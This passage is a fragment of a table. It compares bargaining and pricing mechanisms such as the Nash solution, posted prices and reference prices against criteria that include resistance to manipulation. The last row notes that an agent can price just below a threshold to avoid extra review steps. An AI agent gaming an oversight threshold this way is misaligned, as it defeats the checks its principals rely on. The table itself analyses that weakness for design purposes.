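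| Use the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | Yes | No: it also needs both sides' utilities | No, only in tests that also assign utilities | No: either side can misstate its position |
| Sell at a posted price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if whoever sets it has no stake |
| Sell near a reference price | Yes | Yes | Yes, from outside offers and sales | Mostly: the dealer may arrange a false offer |
| **Combined** | | | | |
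| Take extra steps above a price threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, with comparable sales and the log | Partly: the agent can price just below it |
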